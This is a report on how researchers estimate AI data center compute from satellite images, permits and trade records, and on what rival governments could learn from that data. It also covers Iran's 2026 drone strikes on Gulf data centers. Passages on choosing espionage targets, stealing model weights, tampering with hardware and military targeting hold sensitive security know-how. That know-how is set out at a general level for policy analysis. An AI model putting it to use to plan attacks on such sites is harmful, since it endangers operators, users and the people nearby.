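# Public data on AI compute: what authoritarian governments could do with it, and what democracies gain from its release

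## What is published about AI compute, and how it is worked out

AI compute is the processing capacity of chips specialized for training and running AI models. Most of it is in AI data centers, which are buildings or groups of nearby buildings that house these chips under one owner or operator. Companies rarely describe these sites fully, so researchers, market analysts and journalists have published their own estimates of where the sites are, how much computing power each one has and how fast it is growing. They rely on open-source intelligence, which means findings from material anyone can lawfully obtain, such as permits, news reports, company statements and commercial satellite images.

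Anyone can read the estimates, including governments that compete with the country whose data centers appear in them. Publishers have to weigh the risk of informing those governments against what the public gains. In this report, a publisher is any person or organization that compiles compute data and decides whether to release it, from a nonprofit to a satellite company.

### Why outsiders count chips

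Developers have made AI models more capable in large part by training them with more compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown four to five times a year since 2010. Companies also need compute to run models for their users. The number of chips a company or country has therefore gives outsiders a rough idea of what it could train and how widely it could use the result. Governments know less about this than they once did. In the paper's dataset, companies' share of total compute rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share held by public bodies, which used to own the leading machines, fell below 20%.

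AI chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, the dominant AI chip of 2024. Chipmakers had delivered roughly 15 million H100e by late 2025, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), in which the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI announced its database of AI data centers. A year later, the largest site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that it held 1.475 million H100e, about a tenth of the late-2025 world total.

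The other unit is the watt, which measures IT power, the electrical power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and AI chips produce a lot of it in a small space. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a single cabinet of 72 Nvidia chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center. Operators carry the heat away in liquid and release it outdoors, usually through rows of large fans. An observer who can count the fans can estimate the heat, then use that to estimate the power and the number of chips.

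### What the publications contain

Epoch AI's data center hub is the fullest free source. Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers* (2025) offers the data as a download that anyone may reuse with credit. Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to its fields, also gives the number of sites for which each field has an entry. When the hub held 96 sites, the counts were these:

| Fact about a site | Sites with an entry, of 96 |
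|---|---|
| IT power, compute, capital cost, country | 96 |
| Owner of the chips | 86 |
| Street address, from public records | 82 |
| AI company using the chips | 71 |
| Energy companies supplying the site | 19 |
| Construction companies | 6 |

Each site has a series of dated entries, 576 across all sites, on the state of construction and the capacity in service. Some entries draw on simple visual clues. For example, Epoch AI's researchers saw fewer cars parked beside two finished-looking buildings in Texas than beside the two already running, and concluded that the newer pair might still be starting up. Another 248 entries give the type and number of chips and note whether a company disclosed the figure or Epoch AI estimated it. Epoch AI labels the names of owners and users "confident", "likely" or "speculative".

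Epoch AI also publishes national totals, but its figures for China's share differ by a factor of almost three because they measure different things, so a figure quoted without its definition can mislead. The dataset of Pilz and colleagues covers a sample of known machines, and in it China had 15% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in early 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page covers all chips since 2022 by the country they ended up in. It gives China about 10% and the United States 72%, an estimate based on customs records and Chinese production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counts chips by the companies that own them and puts Chinese companies at just over 5% at the end of 2025, leaving out smuggled chips.

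### Who publishes

Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) describes the organization's first attempt at a census, a list of large clusters of AI chips. Pilz and colleagues built the list by running automated web searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" over six years of results. They used a language model to pull names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages and then checked the candidates by hand, which left about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. The method could find only systems that had already been announced, so the dataset covered 43% of Meta's computing power, 10% of that of Amazon's cloud business and less than 4% of Google's own chips. Overall, it covered 10–20% of the world's total. Epoch AI hid the names of the Chinese systems in the dataset and rounded their numbers to protect its sources.

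Epoch AI's researchers used satellite images and permits for the hub, so that they could measure sites whose owners had announced little. The hub opened on November 4, 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 2.5 million H100e, or 15% of the world's stock. By the end of November 2026 it listed 99 sites with a total of 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power. Most are in the United States, but some are in Malaysia, China and elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that the hub covered 46% of the AI compute deployed worldwide on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The hub's compute and the world total are both estimates, and the world total comes from Epoch AI's separate work on chip sales.

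Paying customers can get more data. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a database of over 5,000 data centers of all kinds, compiled from property records, permits, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images analyzed with the help of software. Its *Datacenter Industry Model* page lists cloud companies, chip vendors and investors as the buyers. The firm advertises that it can identify which data center customer each megawatt serves, and can divide the power OpenAI and Anthropic use in each building between training and everyday operation. Outsiders cannot easily test these claims because, as Pilz and colleagues note, commercial databases usually come without their methods and sources.

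Several directories list only basic facts about data centers. Data Center Map started its list in 2007 and fills it from operators' submissions and its own searches (*About our Data*). No such list is complete, because no law requires data centers to register centrally. The energy-data firm Cleanview found more than 500 planned American sites, using state environmental permits as one of its main sources (*How we identified 500+ planned data centers*). It reports that developers often hide behind holding companies with unrelated names for as long as they can.

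These databases draw on press reports and are also a source for them. Epoch AI first learned of Amazon's sites in Mississippi from the New York Times, and news outlets have since reported on Epoch AI's map.

### From a satellite image to a chip count

A search for an AI data center begins with a lead, such as an announcement, a news story or a social media post, which often gives only a county as the location. Epoch AI's researchers then scan free satellite images for freshly cleared land and large new buildings, and compare what they find with sites they already know. They have also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance while looking for a Meta site in the same Ohio business park. They distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory by its combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation. If the images are inconclusive, they look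 for a permit or another document with a more precise address.

Once the team has found a site, it tracks changes there over time. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of about ten meters, which is enough to show when land was cleared and when roofs were closed. To count fans, the team needs commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimeters or finer. It occasionally adds video or heat images from drones to help tell whether a building is operating.

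Permits contain information that the images lack, especially the plans. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit because their backup generators burn diesel, and the application lists the number and size of the planned generators. Operators often install enough generators to power the whole site, so their total capacity gives a first estimate of the site's power demand. This method is becoming less reliable because the largest AI data centers increasingly install far less backup capacity than their peak demand. Permit files may also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

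Company statements are a third source, and they need checking. For the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained image analyst compared announcements by Khazna, a developer in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), with satellite images of its site in Ajman. Khazna reported in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved the date to December 2026 for the initial phase alone.

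With the cooling equipment counted, the arithmetic starts. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which gives the capacity of one unit from its type, its floor space and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas from the Epoch AI documentation turn this into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

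Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling equipment must also remove heat from lighting and power supplies, and dividing by the cooling overhead excludes that heat. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

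A Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska allowed a direct test of the model. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these, the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry's standard conversion is one cooling-tower ton for every three gallons a minute, and each ton removes 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies 211.7 MW. The two figures differ by less than 1%. However, Epoch AI has been able to compare an estimate with a true cooling capacity in only two cases, and the test does not check the later steps from cooling capacity to chips.

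Those steps depend on which chips are inside. Sometimes a company has disclosed them. More often Epoch AI infers the type from its estimates of which chips the owner was buying one quarter earlier. It then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including that chip's share of the other equipment:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100e = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup>

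The last number is the peak speed of one H100 in the 8-bit arithmetic that developers now commonly use for training.

Take a site with 100 MW of IT power, filled with the Blackwell chips of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* page lists 1,200 watts and 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for each chip. (Nvidia's own specifications work out at twice that speed, but they assume a shortcut called sparsity that most training runs do not use, so analysts halve them.) For this system Epoch AI calculates a server overhead of 1.53, to cover the processors and other parts in the same cabinet, and an IT overhead of 1.14 for equipment such as network switches. The sums are then:

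100,000,000 W ÷ (1,200 W × 1.53 × 1.14) ≈ 47,800 chips

47,800 × 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> ÷ 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> ≈ 121,000 H100e

With a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole site would need 140 MW. At Epoch AI's standard rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, it would cost about $3.8 billion, including $2.6 billion for servers and networks. The example is close to real entries in the hub. When OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had two buildings running, Epoch AI listed it at 206 MW and 254,674 H100e. That is 1,236 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,207 in the example.

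### How far the numbers can be trusted

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the 100 MW site, that range is 71 to 140 MW, or 86,000 to 169,000 H100e if the assumed chip type is correct.

Epoch AI's cooling model gave results between 77% and 118% of the other figures available for comparison, such as known chip counts. However, the institute used the same comparisons to adjust the model, so they somewhat overstate how accurate it would be on new sites. Product specifications leave room for an error of up to a factor of two, and misreading an image can cause a larger one. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and estimated 1.5 GW for a single building, which was plainly too much for its size.

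Independent evidence narrows the range. Epoch AI has six sources on total power at Abilene, some direct reports and some its own models. Their figures run from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

The guess about which chips a site uses can matter more than the estimate of its power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry, on a site in Inner Mongolia, gives 170 MW of IT power but only 81,000 H100e, because Huawei's chips do much less computing per watt. With Nvidia's GB200 chips, the same power would support more than 200,000 H100e. Someone who estimated the site's power correctly from overhead images but assumed it used GB200s would overstate its compute by a factor of two and a half.

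Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who both worked on the 2025 dataset, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking compute because chip numbers, chip types and power consumption are hard to determine from them. The Federation of American Scientists report takes a similar position. It accepts that no image reveals the chips, but supports using images to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI mostly deduces its chip counts from power and purchasing records, so the counts are only as accurate as those records.

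All the figures describe capacity. Actual consumption is typically 60–80% of that, and images don't show what the chips are working on. The method misses some sites altogether. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans visible from above, yet one can house tens of thousands of the company's own chips. Data centers below 100 MW attract less notice and could together hold a great deal of compute. Forecasts depend on owners' plans, which can change. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025.

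The data is weakest on who uses each site, which makes it hard to work out how much compute a particular AI developer controls. AI developers rent much of their compute from cloud companies, under agreements that are often secret, so a site's owner may not be its user. According to Epoch AI, for example, SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 1 and Anthropic uses them. In China, the owner may be uncertain as well. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* entry attributes 123,000 H100e in Inner Mongolia to ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, only as a possibility.

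### Readers, rivals and partners

All of this starts from material that was already public, so the harm or good a publication does depends on its counterfactual uplift, meaning what it lets a reader do that they could not otherwise have done, or not as soon or as cheaply. A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, and the Federation of American Scientists report warns that reading one takes training and that finding an unknown site from images alone may not be feasible. Epoch AI publishes the results of that work for free. It also combines permits, images and purchasing records into estimates that none of them contains separately. This is an instance of the mosaic effect, the extra knowledge gained when separately harmless facts are put together. The uplift differs between readers, so a county official gains a good deal from these estimates, while a bank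 that already subscribes to SemiAnalysis gains little.

It also matters which governments read the data. A state is authoritarian if voters cannot remove its rulers through free elections, and a rival if it competes with, or is hostile to, the country whose compute the data describes. China is both from an American point of view. The UAE is authoritarian but a US partner. President Trump announced agreements in May 2025 to build advanced AI data centers there and in Saudi Arabia, and the US Commerce Department decided that November to allow sales of advanced chips to the UAE. Data on an Emirati site may therefore expose American interests to a third government. When Epoch AI measures a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, the United States is the rival state reading about it.

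Supporters of publication say it corrects an imbalance. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI points out that insiders already have proprietary data while many other people have none. Those who worry about publication can cite Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, which predicts that data centers will attract adversaries who want to disrupt economies or harm rivals. A free list of the largest sites could save such adversaries time.

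## What a rival government can learn from published compute data

A government can benefit from published compute data without attacking any sites. It can use national compute totals to judge how far ahead a rival is and to set its own spending. It can learn from studies of its own chip industry which shortages foreigners have noticed and might make worse. Records of who uses which site could help it decide where to spy, and researchers' notes on how they find sites could help it hide its own.

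| Aim | Published data it needs | How exact | What else it needs | What it has anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the gap and set spending | National totals and growth rates | Within a factor of about two | Its own totals, and a view of what more compute would achieve | Company accounts, announcements, bank forecasts |
| Learn which shortages foreigners have noticed | Studies of its chip and memory supply | The name of the scarce part is enough | Factories, engineers, foreign suppliers | Its own companies' order books, foreign trade press, published export rules |
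| Direct espionage | Who uses and supplies each building | The right name for the right building | Hackers, insiders or altered hardware | News reports, paid databases, its own agents and satellites |
| Hide its own sites | Notes on how outsiders detect them | The specific signs | Control over builders and local officials | Satellite images of its own sites |

The examples below are Chinese, since the United States and China are far ahead of all other countries in AI.

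### Judging the gap

Rough numbers are enough for a budget decision. According to the national shares in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. A planner who learned that the true ratio was five to one would hardly change the budget. Rough numbers are also enough to compare single sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, the largest American one. Epoch AI's directory lists 81,000 H100 equivalents for the Huawei site, which would make it 5.5%, but both figures put the site at less than a tenth of Colossus 2's compute.

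The Chinese government doesn't need foreigners to tell it its own total. According to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), the National Data Administration counted 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. One petaFLOPS is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. If the count is in 16-bit operations, at which an H100 peaks at 0.989 petaFLOPS, it converts as follows:

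1,590,000 ÷ 0.989 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by then, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, which is fairly close to the official count, though the two figures may not cover the same machines.

Chinese officials also compared China's compute with the rest of the world's and planned its expansion before Epoch AI released its first list of clusters in 2025. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, compared China's growth in computing power with the world average in its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)*. The ministry and other agencies then set national targets for 2023 to 2025 in the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*.

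Chinese state institutions use the foreign data, but there is little public evidence of it. The clearest case is CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), the institute's report on the AI industry. It forecasts that the power of the world's top AI clusters will grow about 4.2 times a year over the next three years, compared with a doubling each year since 2019. CAICT presents this as its own calculation, and the chart beside the text credits both CAICT and Epoch AI. CAICT's 90% confidence interval is 3.1 to 5.3 times a year, which compounds to a 30-fold to 150-fold increase over three years. That range is precise enough for CAICT's argument that electricity is becoming the main limit on cluster size and will be the "second battlefield" of the compute race.

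CAICT also credits Epoch AI for charts of how much data developers train their models on, and uses them to argue that China should put data quality ahead of quantity. For the scale of investment, it cites Morgan Stanley's forecast that eleven large cloud companies would spend $445 billion in 2025. This is what one would expect from any industry analyst. These uses concern trends, for which Epoch AI is a convenient source but far from the only one.

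Other Chinese writers reach similar conclusions without compute data. *中美人工智能赋能产业发展的现状、趋势及政策建议* (Xu, 2025), a paper from the research institute of the state-owned Bank of China, compares American and Chinese models using Stanford University's AI Index. It calls AI chips a chokepoint and urges the state to speed up the development of domestic chips, without citing Epoch AI or SemiAnalysis. State media also use foreign figures to persuade readers. The China Daily article *Report affirms China's AI rise* (Cheng, 2026) cites the AI Index as evidence that China is catching up despite a 23-fold American lead in investment. Estimates that China has a tenth of the world's compute fit that message less well.

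Citations can't show how widely officials read the data, because intelligence services and military staffs have little reason to name their sources. Citations also don't show what a government does with the knowledge. A government that finds itself far behind might spend more or might give up, and formal models of AI races address this question.

### Huawei's memory shortage

Studies of a rival's chip industry raise a harder problem, because they can inform both the government that wants to restrict that industry and the government that wants to build it up. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. The United States restricts sales to China of advanced chips, of the memory they need and of the machines for making them. In September 2026 Epoch AI published a study of Huawei's plans by Venkat Somala, *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*

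Its main estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, while Nvidia will make 23 million H100e. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% even at the extremes of the confidence intervals.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit, according to the study. HBM is made of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor, which would otherwise sit idle waiting for data. Chinese factories are only beginning to make it in volume. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei can build 240,000 of its 2026 chips with Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or obtained from smugglers in 2025, and 80,000 use HBM smuggled in 2026. The stockpile should run out in 2026.

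To see what happens next, Somala considers only the chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM and splits the gap with Nvidia into two parts:

Gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so the total gap is nearly 200-fold. By 2028 Chinese memory makers reduce the memory gap to 11-fold, but Nvidia's better chips widen the gap in compute per gigabyte to about 9-fold, which leaves a total gap of about 100-fold. More memory would therefore help Huawei a great deal at first and less later, as its weaker processors became the limit. Even a very optimistic expansion of Chinese memory production would give Huawei the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, no more than 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

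In Washington, these results support keeping the controls, especially those on memory. They also indicate that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply it with in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses Huawei's production gap to argue against selling China Nvidia's H200 chip. It calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

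A planner in Beijing would probably learn little from the same study, which can be read as advice to expand memory production, improve the processors and expect tighter controls on both. Huawei was already mass-producing a chip built around slower memory in early 2026, months before the study appeared, so its engineers must have planned for the shortage well before that. Chinese firms also evidently anticipated the American controls on foreign HBM without Epoch AI's help, since they accumulated about 13 million stacks of it in the last months of 2024, just before the controls took effect.

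Others had also publicly identified Huawei's weak points. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* described the company's dependence on memory from Samsung, processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and American, Dutch and Japanese equipment. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identified software as another bottleneck. Huawei also publishes its own plans, and presented an accelerated version of its roadmap at its annual conference in September 2026 (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*).

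An appendix to the Huawei study is more sensitive. Huawei hopes to make up for its less advanced manufacturing by stacking two or more layers of processor circuits, and the appendix lists the tools for each step and whether American controls cover them. Most of the tools for bonding the layers are uncontrolled. The table could help American officials draft new controls and Chinese buyers decide what to order first. Buyers seem to have acted before it was published, though. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of the bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. The export rules are also public, so a company can look up whether it may buy a tool.

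Beijing could still learn from the study how much outsiders know. For example, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the HBM from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, in 2026. The two companies know the real share, so they can see whether the estimate is too high or too low. If it is too low, they have a reason to keep quiet. Central officials might also value an independent check on what Huawei tells them about its progress. That may be the most realistic benefit to the Chinese government, since a state that controls information tightly can have trouble getting candid reports from its companies.

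American officials cannot ask CXMT for its production figures, so they stand to learn more than Chinese officials do from a study of Chinese supply. It is unclear whether they acted on this study. In *AI*, a newsletter commentary, Parekh (2026) describes moves by Washington and American AI companies in November 2026 to cut off smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the use of American models' output for training. Epoch AI had published its smuggling estimate that April and further evidence in September, but the order of events does not show that its work led to the moves.

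### Choosing where to spy

An AI data center is worth spying on mostly for what it stores, especially a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone who copies them can use to run the model. A spy therefore wants to know which company uses a building and what for, and capacity matters mainly as a hint of which sites are important. Epoch AI's hub names a user for most of its sites, though some of the names are guesses. SemiAnalysis advertises that it can tell how much of a building's power goes to training. If it can, its paid database would be the better guide, and a rival government could try to subscribe through a front company.

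Attacking a data center is harder than choosing which one to attack, and knowing a site's location and power capacity doesn't give a rival government the access or technical knowledge it would need. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, for which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy consulted 21 experts, describes several kinds of attack. An attacker could work out encryption keys by measuring electromagnetic or power signals from the chips, but this takes detailed knowledge of hardware whose designs are secret. Tampering with equipment before it is installed requires reaching a supplier. To steal a model's weights, an attacker has to get into the system and then move very large files out without anyone noticing.

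A government like China's could also get into a data center without knowing its location. According to IAPS, Chinese state-sponsored hackers have stayed inside critical American networks undetected for months or even years. Western data centers also contain components made in China, which Beijing might be able to tamper with during manufacturing. Published names of a site's contractors could help it find a supplier to target faster, but the hub seldom lists them.

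*The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes an even simpler method, renting space in the same building. Shared facilities hold roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity, and American and Chinese companies compete for the same scarce space in Southeast Asia. A tenant or maintenance contractor there could plant a device near another company's servers or swap a part. The useful data here would be a list of tenants, which landlords rarely disclose.

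Publishing lists of data center tenants could help either the United States or China. Shah and Feldman want companies that handle advanced AI to know who their neighbors are, and a public record would let an American company avoid a building with a Chinese tenant. But a Chinese company could use the same record to choose a building with an American tenant. A landlord could avoid this problem by sharing the names only with its own tenants. Specific security flaws are far more useful to a spy than tenant names, and an April 2025 report on data center security was redacted before release.

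### Learning what outsiders can detect

The notes that let readers check an estimate also show a site's owner which evidence revealed its activity. In Epoch AI's entry for Huawei's Inner Mongolia site, for example, researchers explain that they judged one building to be running because it was structurally complete and its cooling tower fans left colored streaks in the satellite image, a sign that they were turning. They also looked for water vapor above the towers and for parked cars. For another building, they relied on a local government announcement that its "completion acceptance filing" had gone through around September 23, 2026. They allowed three more months for installing servers and projected that the building would open in December.

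A government that wanted to hide its sites could stop a local announcement with almost no effort, but would find some of the other signs much harder to remove. In this case, outsiders would have lost only a little information without the announcement, because images from August already showed little construction work left at the building. Stopping announcements would harm forecasts more, because Epoch AI's estimate for a future building there relies on two reported numbers that images of a building site don't contain. Epoch AI starts from reports that the building will hold 100,000 Huawei chips, then adjusts by a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the surrounding development zone.

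Epoch AI stresses that the massive cooling machines a large site needs are hard to hide. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans, but Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. A site with hidden fans would also still give off heat. *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, a sales page from the satellite company SatVu, claims that heat images often show a site starting up days or weeks before any announcement. A state could spread its chips over many small sites, which are harder to find, but the chips would then run less efficiently as one system.

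Trade statistics are more exposed. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a pattern consistent with large-scale chip smuggling. The Huawei study's figure for smuggled memory is based on monthly revenue reports from two distributors that analysts suspect of involvement in the smuggling, and Epoch AI calls the figure highly speculative. Anyone involved in the trade can now learn that outsiders watch these records. China could respond by publishing its customs data in less detail, and it has closed other sources after foreign researchers used them.

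Publication adds more to this use than to the other three. A government can photograph its own sites, but it can't easily guess which notice or statistic a foreign researcher will find useful until the researcher says so. Concealment would most hurt those without satellites or agents of their own, including researchers, journalists and smaller governments. The Federation of American Scientists report suggests that satellite images could one day help verify international agreements on AI. That would be harder if governments had learned to avoid detection.

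A publisher can limit what a rival government learns by explaining its general method but giving less detail about how it confirmed a particular site. Readers would then have to take more of each estimate on trust.

### Whether the data helps a government repress its own people

Some critics might go further and say that compute data helps authoritarian governments build AI for surveillance and censorship. For a publication to have that effect, all of the following would have to happen:

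1. Officials learn something from it that they did not already know.
2. They change their spending or supply policy as a result.
3. The change produces more or better chips than the country would otherwise have had.
4. Security agencies get some of the extra compute.
5. The agencies use it to do something they could not do with the compute they had.

The Huawei case makes the first step doubtful, since the company was already working around its memory shortage. The third step takes years because it depends on new factories and scarce machines.

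The last step is also weak, because much surveillance work needs little compute compared with a country's total. CAICT reports that a single machine with eight Baidu chips can run the full version of DeepSeek-R1, a capable Chinese language model that anyone can download. A police department could afford such a machine no matter how large the gap between Huawei and Nvidia was.

Monitoring a whole population takes more computing power, but China may already have enough to monitor text. According to CAICT, ByteDance's cloud business alone processed an average of 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day in October 2025. That is about 21,000 tokens a day for each of China's 1.4 billion people, probably more than most of them write. The government would have to take this capacity away from paying customers. Analyzing video from millions of cameras would need far more capacity, so a larger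 national supply of chips could make a difference there.

Even so, published estimates add to that supply only through the first three steps, while a chip sale adds to it directly. The three million H200s in the Council on Foreign Relations' example would equal about 3 million H100e, nearly twice China's official count at the end of 2025.

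## Data centers as military targets: the Gulf in 2026

In late February 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and some of the drones hit data centers. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, nobody had used physical force against public cloud infrastructure before. The war is therefore the first real case for examining whether public information about data centers helps attackers.

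### The strikes and the threat to Stargate

Before sunrise on March 1, Iranian Shahed drones struck two data centers in the UAE belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. RUSI attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike, while AWS, in a statement in Fortune (2026), mentioned a drone that landed close by. According to Brookings, Iranian state media said that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite branch of Iran's armed forces, had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site for supporting American military and intelligence operations.

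The strikes disrupted banking, payment and ride-hailing services for more than 24 hours, according to Tarre (2026), in *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus*. AWS urged customers to move their work to other regions, and most have since done so. But AWS announced in September that it could not recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline.

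After the first strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published the Guard's list of "legitimate targets", which included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) cites a March finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Iran's target list had grown to 29 technology facilities in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. The Guard later threatened 18 American companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Iran Threatens to Bomb $30B Stargate AI Datacenter in the UAE*. On April 2 Iran claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai. That claim is disputed, and Dubai's media office at first called it "fake news", as w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* reports.

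A day later the Guard released a video about Stargate UAE, the AI campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi. In it, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a military spokesman, threatened energy and technology companies across the region that have American shareholders if the United States carried out its threats against Iran's power plants. The video then cut to a satellite image of the construction site, with the words "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." Tarre calls this the first time the Guard had singled out a facility, although the count of 29 facilities suggests Iran already had a list of buildings.

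Tarre found no confirmed attack on the campus as of April 7, and a ceasefire followed within days. The threat seems to have changed the project anyway. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was quietly revising them, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Four said the planned 5 GW would probably be spread over several sites around the country instead of a single campus. The first 1 GW phase was expected to continue. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not determine how close the government was to a final decision.

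Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, the campus's entry in the data center hub, still listed the site as under construction on November 23, 2026, and projected that the first 200 MW would be running in December. However, the entry's latest satellite image dates from November 2025, before the war, so the projection is weak evidence of whether the fighting caused a delay.

### Which facts an attacker needs

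RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE data centers on purpose, because Iran's other strikes in the Gulf were fairly precise and the drones could easily hit a building that large. To choose such a target, a military has to know where it is. It may also need to know the site's capacity or users, depending on what it hopes to achieve.

| Fact about a site | Who makes it public | When an attacker needs it |
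|---|---|---|
| Existence and owner | Mostly the companies | For any deliberate attack |
| Position | Directories, permits, anyone who searches satellite images | For any deliberate attack |
| Compute | Companies in part, outside analysts in more detail | To reduce a rival's AI capacity |
| Military use | Rarely anyone | To weaken military operations |

Iran could have learned the details of Stargate UAE from the news, because the companies behind the project publicized it themselves. In May 2025, Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) reported their announcement that the first phase would have a capacity of 1 GW, use Nvidia's GB300 systems and bring its first 200 MW into service in 2026. The article also gave the campus's full area as ten square miles and named the American and Japanese partners. That October, Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center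 takes shape* (2025) ran a construction photograph from the UAE's state news agency.

The site took some work to find, but construction on that scale is visible in satellite images. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing, which even free images can show, to June 2025, almost ten months before the video. Epoch AI (2025) wrote in its November 2025 newsletter that it had "located and analysed" the data center. But Reuters described the location as not publicly known when two people confirmed it in September 2026, and Data Center Map's *Stargate UAE* entry also says the exact location is not public. These accounts are compatible if specialists could find the site but few other people knew where it was.

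None of these reports says that Iran used Epoch AI's hub or any other public compute database. They also don't identify the source of the satellite image in the video, or establish whether Google had obscured the site or just had older pictures of it. The lack of any mention of a database is weak evidence that Iran didn't use one, because the Guard had an obvious reason to present the discovery as its own work. If Iran did use one, it probably saved some time on a search it could have done itself.

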